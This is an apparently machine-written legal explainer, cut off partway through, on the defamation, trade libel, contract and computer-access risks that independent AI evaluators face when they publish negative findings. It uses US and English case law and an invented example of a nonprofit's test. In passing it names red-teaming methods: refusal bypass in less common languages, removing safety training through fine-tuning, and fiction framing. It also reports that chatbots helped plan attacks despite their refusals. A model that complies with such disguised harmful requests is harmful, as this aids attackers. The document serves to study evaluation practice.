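# Legal risks for independent evaluators who publish negative findings about AI developers

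## How testing an AI model can lead to a legal claim

Independent evaluation is the testing of an AI model by people outside the company that developed it. An evaluator may be a university group, a nonprofit, a journalist, a consultancy or a government office. The evaluator sends the model questions or tasks, records the answers, and reports how often the model did something it should not have done. In November 2026, for instance, a US government watchdog found that four leading chatbots supplied information for hypothetical attacks despite their safety refusals, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026).

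Findings like that can make a developer lose customers. The developer can respond by claiming that the evaluator published something false, broke the contract that comes with every account, or accessed its computers without permission. It can also close the evaluator's account without going to court. These responses pose little risk to a government agency, but much more to a doctoral student who pays for access with a credit card.

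### Who the evaluators are

An uninvited evaluator uses a model as any customer would, with no agreement with the developer beyond the terms of service, the standard contract users accept, and the usage policy, the part of that contract that lists forbidden uses and outputs. Much of the published work on how models fail comes from people in this position. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists many examples, including prompts in less common languages that get past a model's refusals, persuasion techniques, and ways of removing safety training through a developer's own customisation tools. Most of the people who wrote the paper do such research themselves, so they know the subject and also have a stake in it.

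Some uninvited evaluators don't need an account. Developers such as Meta publish the weights of certain models, the numbers that make up the trained system, and anyone with suitable hardware can run them. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers test Meta's Llama models so heavily partly because nobody can terminate their accounts for what they type into a model on their own machines. Downloadable weights still come with a licence. The Llama 2 licence ended a user's access if the user brought the model's outputs into intellectual property litigation.

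A contracted evaluator works under a negotiated agreement, usually with duties of confidentiality, and sees far more than an outside evaluator. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, got access to the most capable internal systems at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information about how the companies used them. No company could veto the public report, but each could remove its own non-public information, and each could silently leave the exercise before approving any of that information for release. In a passage about how much its work depends on good relations with the companies, METR also admits that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

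Terms can differ from one review to the next, even when the evaluator and developer are the same. Anthropic had the right to veto the whole of METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but removed nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed a few weeks later, under newer terms with much deeper access. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, writes that Anthropic keeps a right to review and approve reports by firms it has not worked with before. Evaluators have no common standard to appeal to. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges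 this lack of a standard for "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the company with access close to an employee's.

A contracted evaluator is much less likely to be accused of trespass, but much more likely to have made promises about what it will publish. It also needs the developer to agree to the testing. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a British safety institute for testing.

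### Four steps of an evaluation

An evaluator who opens an account to test a model accepts the developer's terms, and breaking them can support a claim for breach of contract. The same login may also lead to a claim of computer misuse, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal statute that punishes access to a computer without authorization, allows private suits. The risk grows once a developer has told the evaluator to stop using its service. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. All five prohibited "platform abuse", which often included evading a ban. The terms may also determine where a dispute is heard, which is Texas for xAI and Hangzhou for DeepSeek.

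Red teaming is testing that deliberately tries to make a model behave in ways its developer forbids. To find out whether a model will help someone build a weapon, for example, an evaluator has to ask it for that help, and the request itself usually breaches the developer's terms. Longpre and colleagues found that in March 2024 the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of the research that had exposed their models' weaknesses. A developer might add a CFAA claim, arguing that the evaluator went beyond the access it had permission for. It might also argue that a model's safeguards are technical locks protected by Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing such locks on copyrighted works. If the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* is right about the Copyright Office's position,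 that argument looks weak for the most common techniques, but the Center thinks other techniques still carry risk under both statutes.

Evaluators need records of a model's outputs to support their findings before a sceptical reader or a judge, but keeping those records carries legal risk. The logs that show a finding is accurate also show which forbidden requests the evaluator sent. Some material, especially images and video, is illegal to generate for any purpose, and other outputs may contain personal data. A contracted evaluator's files may also hold trade secrets. According to sources quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI worry that evaluators working on their premises could carry proprietary information to rivals.

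Publishing the findings can lead to different kinds of claims. Defamation is a false statement of fact, made to others, that harms the reputation of a person or company. Trade libel is a false statement about a product that causes its seller a provable financial loss. If the evaluator promised to keep something confidential, or to let the developer read the report first, publishing can also be a breach of contract.

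### How the test was done and what the evaluator said about it

Claims for breach of contract, computer misuse and bypassing copyright locks mostly concern the evaluator's conduct, such as how it got access, what it typed and what it promised. Defamation and trade libel claims concern what it says. In US law an accurate statement of fact is not defamatory, however much business the developer loses over it, but accuracy does not help an evaluator accused of using an account it had no right to use. An evaluator with written permission for every prompt can still defame a developer when it publishes its findings.

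Constitutional free speech protections heavily limit defamation and trade libel claims, but they offer much less defense against claims under contract or computer access rules that apply to everyone. A developer facing a damaging but true report therefore has a reason to complain about how the evaluator tested the model.

The testing itself often does the developer little harm. A company spends almost nothing to produce a thousand chatbot answers. If the developer lost money, that was probably because people read the results, and a court may be unwilling to award damages for that loss without proof that the results were false.

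### Civil and criminal liability, and who pays

A developer can bring a civil case itself. It generally has to show that its version of the facts is more likely true than not, and if it wins, it gets money or a court order. Only a government can bring a criminal case. It must prove the case beyond reasonable doubt, and the penalty may be a fine or prison. In the United States, defamation, trade libel and breach of contract are for practical purposes civil matters.

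Violating the CFAA or Section 1201 can lead to both civil and criminal liability. A violation of Section 1201 is a crime only if it is wilful and for commercial advantage or private financial gain, which would be hard to prove against a charity. Many CFAA violations can be crimes without any such motive. Since 2022, Department of Justice policy has been that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, meaning testing done to find and correct flaws in a manner designed to avoid harm. This offers some protection, but a policy is easier to withdraw than a statute, and it is not obvious that "security" covers a test for racist answers or bad medical advice. A developer's promise not to sue would not remove the risk of prosecution because, as Longpre and colleagues point out, such a promise covers only civil liability.

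Damages are money a court awards, usually to compensate for a loss. In a contract case, the court tries to put the developer in the position it would have been in if the evaluator had kept the agreement. In a defamation case, damages compensate for injury to reputation. A trade libel claim requires special damages, which means the developer must identify specific financial losses and trace them to the statement. Courts can add punitive damages in a defamation case if the behaviour was bad enough, but they do not normally award them for breach of contract.

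An injunction is a court order to do or not do something, such as to stay off the service, return documents or take down a page. Anyone who disobeys one risks punishment for contempt of court. American judges very rarely forbid a publication in advance, because they regard that as close to censorship under the First Amendment. They are more willing to enforce a confidentiality agreement that someone signed, so a contracted evaluator faces a greater risk of an injunction.

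Under the American rule, each side in a lawsuit normally pays its own lawyers, whoever wins. In England and most of Canada, the loser usually pays a large part of the winner's legal fees. The American rule favors the richer party. A small nonprofit can win on every point and still owe its lawyers more than it spends on research in a year, while the developer it beat hardly notices the expense. Legislation or a contract can change this rule. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, warned in its 2023 terms that if a user's knowing infringement of someone's intellectual property cost it money, it might ask a court to make the user pay its legal fees.

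### What each side has at stake

The public has an interest in outside evaluation because a developer's own safety tests are hard for anyone else to check. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), companies do not release evaluations that others can reproduce. Contracted evaluators help, but the developer chooses them and often decides which evidence they may publish. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) attributes the special value of outside evaluation to evaluators' lack of commercial and contractual ties to developers, and only uninvited evaluators are entirely free of such ties.

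Legal uncertainty may also change what researchers look for. Longpre and colleagues, who proposed that developers promise a safe harbor for good-faith research, report that some researchers choose milder tests or share their worst findings only with friends. Their evidence comes from informal conversations with people already in the field. They acknowledge that it misses anyone whom the legal risk deterred altogether, so the real effect could well be larger than they observed.

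Evaluations can go wrong, sometimes through honest mistakes. A Booz Allen executive told Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, that many fail to measure how much a model's answers vary from prompt to prompt. An evaluator could also easily rig a test by trying ten thousand prompts, publishing only the two hundred that worked, and counting every vague answer as a success. A rival could pay for such a test. A company that loses business to a fabricated result has been wronged, and defamation and trade libel law exist to provide a remedy.

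Developers also need rules against misuse that they can enforce. A terrorist and a red teamer may type the same prompt, and the developer can't tell them apart from the words alone. If claiming to be a researcher were enough to excuse a forbidden request, people intending misuse could claim it too. Developers may want assurance during a test that even the evaluators they invited are staying within bounds, according to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025). *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that an evaluation agreement could protect evaluators from liability only while they keep to the agreed scope. Uninvited evaluators have no such agreement to protect them.

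### The example report

The following case is invented, and the claims and protections discussed later all apply to it.

A small nonprofit opens an ordinary paid account with an AI developer and sends the model 1,000 requests that the usage policy forbids. The model complies with 31% of them, compared with the 3% the developer had published. Partway through the test, the developer closes the account, and the nonprofit opens another to finish. It then publishes its results and states that "the developer's safety figure is false". The developer says it lost a $20 million contract because of the report.

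Chance cannot explain the gap between the two figures. If the model really complied with 3% of requests like these, the nonprofit should have seen about 30 compliant answers, give or take ten or so. Either somebody made a mistake or the two tests measured different things. The developer may have used requests typical of its customers while the nonprofit wrote harder ones. It may have tested an earlier version of the model, or not counted partial answers as compliance. Both figures could then be accurate, and the problem would be the word "false". A reader might take it to mean that the developer miscalculated, published a figure that misleads customers, or lied.

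The $20 million is only the developer's allegation so far. The customer might have left because of the 31%, because of the accusation, or because a competitor was cheaper.

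## Defamation: when a negative finding harms a developer's reputation

Companies can sue for defamation just as people can. Defamation law in the United States varies by state, but the First Amendment applies in every state. An American developer that sues over a careful and honest evaluation will probably lose. The evaluator runs much more risk when it accuses the developer of something the results don't show.

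### What the developer must prove

In *TC Heartland LLC v. Susan S. Schiffman*, a dispute over the sweetener Splenda, Chief Judge Catherine Eagles (2026) applied North Carolina's elements of defamation, which are close to those used in most states. The plaintiff must show that the defendant made a false and defamatory statement about the plaintiff to a third party and that the statement injured the plaintiff's reputation. The defendant must also have been at fault, which usually means negligence, or carelessness, if the plaintiff is a private person or company. A public figure has to prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

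A developer can easily show that a published report reached other people. Talking to a journalist who plans to write about the findings also counts as publication in the legal sense. An evaluator can check for mistakes fairly safely by sending a draft only to the developer, because that is not legally publication.

A statement about a model may not count as a statement about the company that made it. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit explained in *Pacira Biosciences, Inc. v. American Society of Anesthesiologists, Inc.* (2023) that defamation protects the plaintiff's reputation, while trade libel protects the reputation of its product. "This model gives dangerous medical advice" is on its face about a product. It would defame the developer only if readers took it to mean that the company was, say, dishonest or indifferent to patients. The developer's lawyers would probably plead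 both defamation and trade libel, as Splenda's maker did.

The last element is harm, which courts in many states presume when the accusation is serious enough, such as one of fraud in the plaintiff's business. But in *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974), the Supreme Court held that a private plaintiff who proves only negligence must show actual injury and cannot collect punitive damages.

### Truth and opinion

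A developer that is a public figure has to prove that the statement is false, though in practice the evaluator will want to prove that it is true. Small errors don't matter, because courts ask only whether the statement is substantially true. They compare the published words' effect on an average reader with the effect the exact truth would have had. If an evaluator reports that a model complied with 31% of forbidden requests and a recount gives 29%, the reader's view of the model hardly changes. If the recount gives 4%, because the grading software had counted refusals as answers, the reader's view would change considerably.

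Only a statement of fact can be false, so the parties in a defamation case often argue about whether the words state a fact or an opinion. The leading case is *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990). An Ohio newspaper columnist wrote that a high-school wrestling coach lied under oath about a brawl at a match. The newspaper argued that this was the columnist's opinion. The Supreme Court refused to give opinion blanket protection, because readers could take the column as an accusation of perjury, and evidence could show whether the coach had committed it. The Court added that putting "in my opinion" before "John Jones is a liar" does not change the accusation.

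An opinion is safer when the speaker gives the facts behind it. Suppose an evaluator writes that a model is unfit for use in schools. If it publishes only that sentence, readers will assume that it knows something damaging, and a court may treat the sentence as implying undisclosed facts. If it also publishes the test questions and the model's answers, readers can see that "unfit" is a judgement and can disagree with it. The facts still have to be true, and omitting any that would have changed a reader's mind weakens the evaluator's defence.

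### ShotSpotter v. VICE

One of the closest cases to AI evaluation involved ShotSpotter, which sells police forces a system that uses microphones and software to detect possible gunshots and estimate where they came from, with human reviewers checking the results. In July 2021 the news company VICE published an article headlined "Police Are Telling ShotSpotter to Alter Evidence from Gunshot-Detecting AI". ShotSpotter sued for about $300 million over fifteen statements, eleven of them in the article, three in an editor's tweets and one in a podcast.

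Judge Sheldon Rennie of the Superior Court of Delaware dismissed the whole of *ShotSpotter Inc. v. VICE Media, LLC* (2022) less than nine months after it began. ShotSpotter objected to the word "alter", but one of its engineers had testified that staff changed how the system classified a sound at customers' request, and that this "happens all the time". In harsher tweets, the editor had written that police asked the company to "fabricate gunshots from thin air", and called one case "Blatant corruption". Rennie held that these were opinions, partly because the language was so heated and partly because each tweet linked to the article or the testimony, so readers could judge for themselves.

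California law, which both sides relied on, protects a fair and true report of court proceedings, and VICE had taken much of its material from court records. Most evaluators won't have this defence, because it doesn't cover new evidence produced by testing a model. But the reasoning about substantial truth and linked sources would apply equally well to an AI evaluation.

VICE's article contained mistakes. It said the company had changed the location of the gunfire in a Chicago murder case, and Rennie accepted that statement as substantially true. According to SoundThinking, as ShotSpotter's owner is now called, VICE later acknowledged that the company had not changed the location. American law tolerates a good deal of error in criticism of a company, which the companies criticized consider a flaw in the law.

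### Whether a developer is a public figure

The actual malice rule comes from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), in which the Supreme Court threw out a libel award that an Alabama city commissioner had won over a civil rights advertisement containing some errors. The Court reasoned that if critics of officials had to guarantee every detail, they would withhold some true criticism too. It later extended the rule to public figures. Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch have called for the Court to reconsider *Sullivan*, but Eagles still applied it in June 2026.

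*Gertz* distinguished two kinds of public figure. Some people and companies are so famous that they count as public figures for every purpose. Others count only for a particular controversy, because they chose to take part in it. A developer might well be the first kind, but an evaluator rarely needs to show that much.

The Splenda case shows what evidence would be enough. TC Heartland, which makes Splenda, claimed to be a private company, and Eagles replied that the argument "borders on the ridiculous". Safety tests of Splenda's main ingredient had gone to the US food regulator. The company employed a public relations firm, promoted Splenda as safe on its website and in press releases, and publicly disputed findings by the World Health Organization. A leading AI developer does most of the same things when it publishes safety results, gives interviews about risk and answers its critics. It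 would have great difficulty claiming to be a private party on the safety of its models.

A small company that sells an appointment-booking model to dentists, and has never said anything about safety, is less likely to count as a public figure, because the controversy has to exist before the evaluator speaks. In *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979), a senator had mocked a scientist's publicly funded research, and the Supreme Court held that the resulting attention did not make the scientist a public figure. An evaluator that picks an obscure developer should therefore assume that carelessness could be enough to make it liable.

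Evaluators can become public figures too. Susan Schiffman, the scientist whom Heartland sued, countersued over attacks on her motives and her science on Heartland's website. Eagles called her status "a closer question" but held that she had become a public figure in the Splenda debate by helping to prepare a press release about her research and giving interviews. Schiffman lost her claim. An evaluator who publicises a finding may have to put up with a harsh and inaccurate reply.

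### How a developer proves actual malice

Actual malice depends on what the researcher thought about the truth of a statement when it was published. Despite the name, it has little to do with spite, since a researcher may detest a company and still believe every word of a report about it. The plaintiff must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil cases usually require.

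Few people admit to publishing something they knew was false, so plaintiffs look for evidence in documents. In *Herbert v. Lando* (1979), the Supreme Court allowed a plaintiff to question journalists about their editorial decisions and what they believed while making them. If a case against an evaluator reaches discovery, the developer can ask for drafts, messages and grading notes. If the evaluator wrote in an early draft that the developer's figure "differs from ours" and in the final version that it is "false", the developer can ask what the evaluator learned in between. A message asking "are we sure about this?" hurts the evaluator's defense if nobody answered it, but helps if the next message describes a recheck.

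The Superior Court of Delaware contrasted ShotSpotter's evidence with stronger evidence in other cases. In one, the voting-machine company Dominion sued Fox News over claims of election fraud. A judge let the case continue because Fox had information from the Justice Department, election experts and Dominion that contradicted the claims, and some Fox reporters had openly rejected them. In an older California case, an author said on television that a man had been convicted of drunk driving, even though the author had read the arrest report, which listed different charges.

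ShotSpotter had nothing like that. It argued that VICE had chosen its story in advance, stood to make money from it, left out favourable facts and refused to retract. Rennie observed that much of this would be true of most published news, and that a publisher has no duty to include flattering facts. He wrote that sloppy reporting does not establish recklessness. ShotSpotter also needed to prove the state of mind of the people responsible for each statement. A research assistant's doubts would therefore count for less than the lead author's if the assistant had no say over the final text and had not passed them on.

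A correction matters most when it arrives before publication and contains something the evaluator can check. A developer that writes only "your results are wrong" gives the evaluator no reason to doubt them. But if the developer sends its prompt set, and this shows that the evaluator misread the published figure, an evaluator that publishes without changes is in the same position as the author with the arrest report. A correction that arrives after publication can't show what the evaluator believed earlier, but repeating the claim after receiving it can be dangerous.

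### Scientific disputes in court

Several courts have given research findings additional protection. The most influential ruling is *ONY, Inc. v. Cornerstone Therapeutics, Inc.* (2013), written by Judge Gerard Lynch of the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states. The case concerned a journal article about lung treatments for premature babies. One manufacturer had paid for the article, which reported that a rival's product was "associated with a 49.6% greater likelihood of death". The rival, ONY, sued over that sentence and four others that made much the same comparison. Its main complaint was that the article left out data on how long babies stayed in hospital, which ONY said would have shown that the two groups were not equally ill to begin with.

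ONY lost before it could gather any evidence. Lynch accepted that a scientific conclusion can in principle be proved or disproved, but he reasoned that such conclusions are tentative, that other researchers can test them, and that judges are poorly equipped to settle disputes about them. His court therefore treated them as closer to opinion, provided that the data are not fraudulent, the author describes the data and methods accurately, and scientists legitimately disagree about the subject. The authors had also disclosed their funding and the study's weaknesses, which helped their defense.

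In *Pacira*, the manufacturer of the painkiller Exparel sued over medical journal articles that concluded the drug was "not superior" to standard local anaesthetics, and over related teaching material that called it "inferior". The manufacturer complained that the authors had picked unfavourable studies and pooled them badly. The Third Circuit considered the content of the statements, whether anyone could verify them, and their context. It found the wording loose and the conclusions openly tentative, and noted that the readers were specialists who could inspect the methods. It held that complaints about method concern whether a study is reliable, not whether its conclusion can be true or false.

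That distinction is hard to accept in full, since evidence can surely settle whether one painkiller works better than another. The Digital Media Law Project's *Distinguishing Fact from Opinion* had already criticised *ONY* for complicating the law of opinion with distinctions based on scientific merit. The practical argument for both rulings is stronger than the logical one. Almost every study has methodological flaws, so if any flaw could support a lawsuit, companies could sue over almost any study.

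Both suits were over products, and neither included a defamation claim, but the courts drew on the limits that apply to defamation. *Gino v. Harvard* was a defamation case about a person. Three business-school professors who write the blog Data Colada told Harvard, and later their readers, that four papers co-authored by Francesca Gino contained fabricated data. Gino, a Harvard professor known for research on dishonesty, denied altering any data and sued the university and the bloggers for $25 million.

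In September 2024, about thirteen months after Gino filed the suit, Judge Myong Joun dismissed every claim against the bloggers. He held that the First Amendment protected their criticisms, which their lawyer described to The Chronicle of Higher Education as "scientific conclusions based on disclosed facts" (*She Sued the Sleuths Who Found Fraud in Her Data*, 2024). *Judge Dismisses Francesca Gino's Defamation Claims Against Harvard & Data Colada* (Byrne, 2024) reports that Joun also treated Gino as a public figure who had to prove actual malice, and found no plausible allegation that Harvard knew its notices to journals were false. Gino's claim that Harvard had broken its employment contract with her survived. Unlike the bloggers, who had no such contract with Gino, many evaluators have one with the developer.

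### Blog posts and leaderboards that nobody peer reviewed

Most AI evaluations appear as blog posts, preprints or tables of scores. Lynch gave considerable weight to journals, which vouch for a minimum of competence and reach readers who can judge the work, but his rule applies to any "speaker or author" who meets the conditions. The Third Circuit declined to hold that articles in academic journals are always immune, and it protected a podcast as well as the articles. What readers could check therefore seems to matter more than where they read it.

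*Gino* is the best precedent for an evaluator with a blog. The posts had not been reviewed by a journal and accused someone of far worse than an inaccurate safety figure, but the authors showed their evidence. Cassava Sciences, a drug company, sued critics including short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls. The judge dismissed that suit too, according to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. Most of the statements were opinion or scientific debate. A few were plausibly defamatory, and the critics escaped liability for those only because Cassava had not adequately alleged actual malice.

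The Splenda case covers what an author says to the public after publishing an article. Schiffman told a television reporter that a single packet contained too much of a compound that damages DNA. Eagles compared each of Schiffman's remarks with the journal article and found that they summarised it accurately, even without all its qualifications. An evaluator could use the same reasoning to defend a blunt thread about a careful paper, but not a thread with no paper behind it.

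Leaderboards, which rank models by score, are harder to classify as fact or opinion. "Model A is safer than model B" resembles the loose comparison in *Pacira*. A score presented alone has much more factual content, and a customer choosing a supplier may lack both the knowledge and the information to question it. An operator can reduce the risk by linking each score to its prompts, grading rules and known weaknesses, since the court in *ShotSpotter* accepted hyperlinks as disclosure.

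Red teamers can't always publish all their evidence, because some of it is dangerous, such as a working nerve agent recipe that a model supplied. They can instead publish the categories of request, the grading rules and redacted examples, and let qualified researchers see the rest. This partial disclosure ought to count in their favor in a defamation suit, but *ONY*, *Pacira* and *Gino* did not involve data that the authors had good reason to withhold.

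Selective reporting is a more common problem. Schiffman left out a negative result from one laboratory. A university committee concluded that she should have reported it but cleared her of misconduct, and Eagles held that the omission did not make the research fraudulent. An evaluator that fails to mention a second, better-behaved version of a model could probably rely on that ruling. But an evaluator that publishes only the prompts that worked, and writes that it sent no others, has described its method falsely and loses the protection of *ONY*.

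*ONY* and *Pacira* do not bind courts in California, where most leading American developers have their headquarters. In 2016 a federal judge in Massachusetts declined to follow *ONY* in a supplement maker's suit against a Harvard doctor, Pieter Cohen, who won only after a jury trial. The protection in *ONY* and *Pacira* is also limited to matters still in dispute, such as how to measure a model's safety. Researchers would not dispute whether a log of 1,000 answers contains 310 compliant ones, so an evaluator needs the older defence of truth for a count like that.

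### The example report, sentence by sentence

The developer in the example published its own safety statistic, so a court would probably treat it as a public figure on that subject. The nonprofit's claim that the model complied with 31% of 1,000 forbidden requests is a statement of fact. If about 310 answers in the logs count as compliant under the grading rules the nonprofit describes, the statement is true and a defamation suit over it fails. The nonprofit should avoid writing "the model complies with 31% of forbidden requests", because that implies the rate holds for any set of requests, which its test can't show.

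"The developer's safety figure is false" is more dangerous, because both rates could be correct. Suppose the model complies with 1% of plain requests for something forbidden and 61% of requests that hide the same thing in fiction. The developer tests 2,900 plain requests and 100 disguised ones, and counts 29 and 61 compliant answers, or 3% of the 3,000. The nonprofit tests 500 of each kind, and although the model behaves exactly the same way, it counts 5 and 305 compliant answers, or 31% of the 1,000.

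Grading can have the same effect. Suppose both sides had used the nonprofit's 1,000 requests, and the model had refused 690, answered 30 fully and answered 280 partially. Someone who counts only full answers will report 3%, while someone who counts partial answers too will report 31%.

If something like this explains the gap, the developer's figure was accurate for the test it ran, and the nonprofit was wrong to call it false. The nonprofit still has two good answers. If it printed both figures and explained its own method, it can argue that readers would have understood "false" as its conclusion that 3% gives a misleading picture of the model. Even if the court reads "false" as a statement of fact, the developer must prove actual malice, and an honest misunderstanding of the developer's test would not be enough. But if the nonprofit's staff had told each other that the developer "probably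 used easier prompts" and published the sentence anyway, the developer has the kind of evidence that ShotSpotter lacked. The nonprofit could instead have written "On our requests, the model complied about ten times as often as the developer's published rate", which makes nearly the same point with very little risk.

"The developer lied" would be a claim about what people at the company knew, and the test provides no evidence of that. Data Colada could point to signs of tampering in the data files, but harder prompts would explain a gap between 3% and 31% just as well as lying would. The nonprofit might argue that the word was only rhetoric. A Delaware court accepted that readers would take a fact-checker's label "Hoax Alert" as a warning of inaccuracy, not an accusation of deliberate lying. That argument might work for an angry social media post, but readers of a technical report are more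 likely to take "lied" literally. The nonprofit should leave the sentence out unless it has evidence of intent, such as an internal email.

### England

English law is harder on defendants. Once a claimant shows that a statement is defamatory, the defendant has to prove that it is substantially true, and public figures don't have to prove actual malice. The Defamation Act 2013 does make it harder for businesses to sue in England and Wales, because they must show that the statement has caused, or is likely to cause, serious financial loss. In *Lachaux v. Independent Print* (2019), the UK Supreme Court held that claimants must prove serious harm from the facts, not just from how damaging the words sound. The developer in the example could point to its $20 million contract if it can show that it lost the customer because of the defamatory words.

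The nonprofit would then have to show that its statement, "the developer's safety figure is false", was true, was honest opinion, or was published in the public interest. For honest opinion, the statement must indicate its basis, and an honest person must have been able to hold the view given the facts at the time. For the public-interest defence, the nonprofit must have reasonably believed that publishing was in the public interest. A court would look at how the nonprofit checked its results and whether it asked the developer for comment. A careful evaluator therefore has a defence even if its finding turns out to be wrong, although under American law an evaluator could have won even if it had been careless.

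The Act also protects statements in a scientific or academic journal if the editor and at least one independent expert reviewed their scientific merit before publication. The protection extends to fair and accurate summaries but is lost if the author acted with malice. A blog post or an unreviewed preprint does not qualify. Much machine-learning research appears in the proceedings of peer-reviewed conferences, and it is unclear whether a court would treat these as a journal.

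One of the cases behind the reform depended on the same distinction between saying a claim is false and saying someone lied. In 2008 the science writer Simon Singh wrote that the British Chiropractic Association "happily promotes bogus treatments", and the association sued him. A judge ruled that the phrase was a factual accusation of knowing dishonesty, which Singh would have had to prove. In 2010 the Court of Appeal reversed that ruling and treated the words as opinion about the evidence. The association then dropped the case, which Singh had spent two years defending.

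An American evaluator with no staff or property in Britain faces less risk. English courts will not hear a defamation claim against a defendant based abroad unless England is clearly the most appropriate place for it. The SPEECH Act, a 2010 US statute, lets American courts enforce a foreign defamation judgment only if the foreign law protected speech at least as much as American law does, or if the defendant would have lost under American law anyway.

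## Trade libel and false advertising: when the statement is about the product

Evaluators mostly publish findings about models, not the companies that make them, so trade libel seems the obvious claim for a developer to bring, though it is hard to win. Consumers Union, the nonprofit that publishes the product-testing magazine *Consumer Reports*, had never paid damages in a case of this kind in 68 years, its president said in the Los Angeles Times' *Suzuki, Consumer Reports Settle Case*. But it had spent thirteen years in court with a loudspeaker maker and eight with a car maker.

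### What the developer must prove

Unlike defamation, trade libel (also called product disparagement or injurious falsehood) compensates a company only for lost money. In *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of US, Inc*, Chief Judge Caffrey (1981) described it as a narrow claim for a purely economic injury, which society considers less important than injury to reputation.

The developer always has to prove that the statement is false. It also has to prove special damages, which courts will not presume. Courts commonly require actual malice as well. The First Amendment imposes that requirement when the developer is a public figure, and the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, applies the same standard to every plaintiff. Not every state has adopted the *Restatement*'s rule. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, noted that Massachusetts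 courts had not decided whether malice is part of the claim.

The Restatement's rule matters most when the developer is too obscure to be a public figure, because carelessness could then be enough for defamation but not for trade libel.

A developer can often plead both defamation and trade libel over one sentence. Someone who reads "the developer's safety figure is false" may conclude that the model is less safe than advertised, which harms the product, and that the company publishes untrustworthy figures, which harms the company. A developer that pleads both may still have a defamation claim if it can't trace a lost sale to the sentence, or a trade libel claim if the judge decides that the sentence is only about the model.

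English law has a similar claim, malicious falsehood, which also requires the claimant to prove falsity and malice. A business need not prove a loss if the words were likely to cause one, but the UK Supreme Court held in *George v Cannell* (2024) that a claimant who lost no money gets only nominal damages.

### Bose and the wandering violins

In May 1970 *Consumer Reports* reviewed two dozen loudspeakers, including the Bose 901, an unconventional model that used reflected as well as direct sound. Its reviewers wrote that a violin seemed ten feet wide and that individual instruments "tended to wander about the room". Consumers Union refused to retract this, and Bose sued in 1971.

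Ten years later, after a 19-day trial without a jury, Judge Anthony Julian rejected most of Bose's complaints. He considered the rating of the speaker's sound quality an opinion, and did not think readers would take the description of giant instruments literally. But Arnold Seligson, the engineer who had run the listening test, testified that the sound had moved only along the wall between the two speakers, so "about the room" was wrong. Seligson insisted that he had meant "along the wall". Julian did not believe that an intelligent man could understand the phrase that way, and concluded that Seligson must have known it was false when he wrote it.

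The First Circuit reversed that decision in 1982, and the Supreme Court agreed, six to three, in *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc.* (1984). Justice John Paul Stevens accepted for the sake of argument that the phrase was false and that Seligson's explanation was not credible. But he reasoned that a witness who refuses to admit a mistake in court may not have noticed it when he made it. He wrote that, under Julian's reasoning, anyone who used a malapropism could be liable, because an intelligent speaker would have to know that the word was wrong.

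Stevens also held that appeal judges must decide for themselves whether the evidence of actual malice is clear and convincing, although they normally defer to the trial court on what someone knew. An evaluator who loses at trial therefore has a better chance on appeal than most defendants.

Chatbot behaviour is often as hard to describe as the sound of the Bose 901. If an evaluator writes that a model "encouraged" a user to stop taking medication, when the transcript shows only that it failed to object, *Bose* would probably protect that as a poor choice of word. It would give less protection to an evaluator who misreported a count. Stevens allowed that a court might infer knowledge of falsity from a false eyewitness account of events that "speak for themselves", and a tally of compliant answers is closer to such an account than a description of stereo sound is.

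The Supreme Court did not decide whether the Constitution requires actual malice in a product case, because Bose had not disputed the requirement. In *Bose Corp. v. Consumers U. of US, Inc* (1981), Judge Julian of the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts had ruled that the Constitution does require it. He reasoned that a manufacturer can measure the harm in money and answer its critics through advertising, while consumers need information that often concerns health or safety. He treated Bose as a public figure because it had spent over $100,000 advertising the speaker in 1969 and had asked magazines to review it.

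### Suzuki and the car that finally tipped

On April 20, 1988, Consumers Union tested the Suzuki Samurai, a small sport utility vehicle, on a course it had used since 1973. Drivers had to swerve around an obstacle and back into their lane. One driver completed 16 runs and another completed 21 without tipping the Samurai, and the second driver rated it above the other three vehicles tested that day. According to a former employee, the editorial director of Consumers Union's magazine then said, "If you can't find someone to roll this car, I will." The technical director, who was not a test driver, drove next, and on his tenth run two wheels left the ground.

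Staff redesigned the course to reproduce what had happened, with less room before the first turn and the obstacle three feet further to the left. One driver tipped the Samurai on his fifteenth run and another on his second. A newer version with a different suspension also tipped, but none of the other vehicles did. *Consumer Reports* rated the Samurai "Not Acceptable". Two months after the article appeared, the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, found that the car's record in real rollover crashes was within the range of most similar vehicles. It also criticised the test for depending on the driver's skill.

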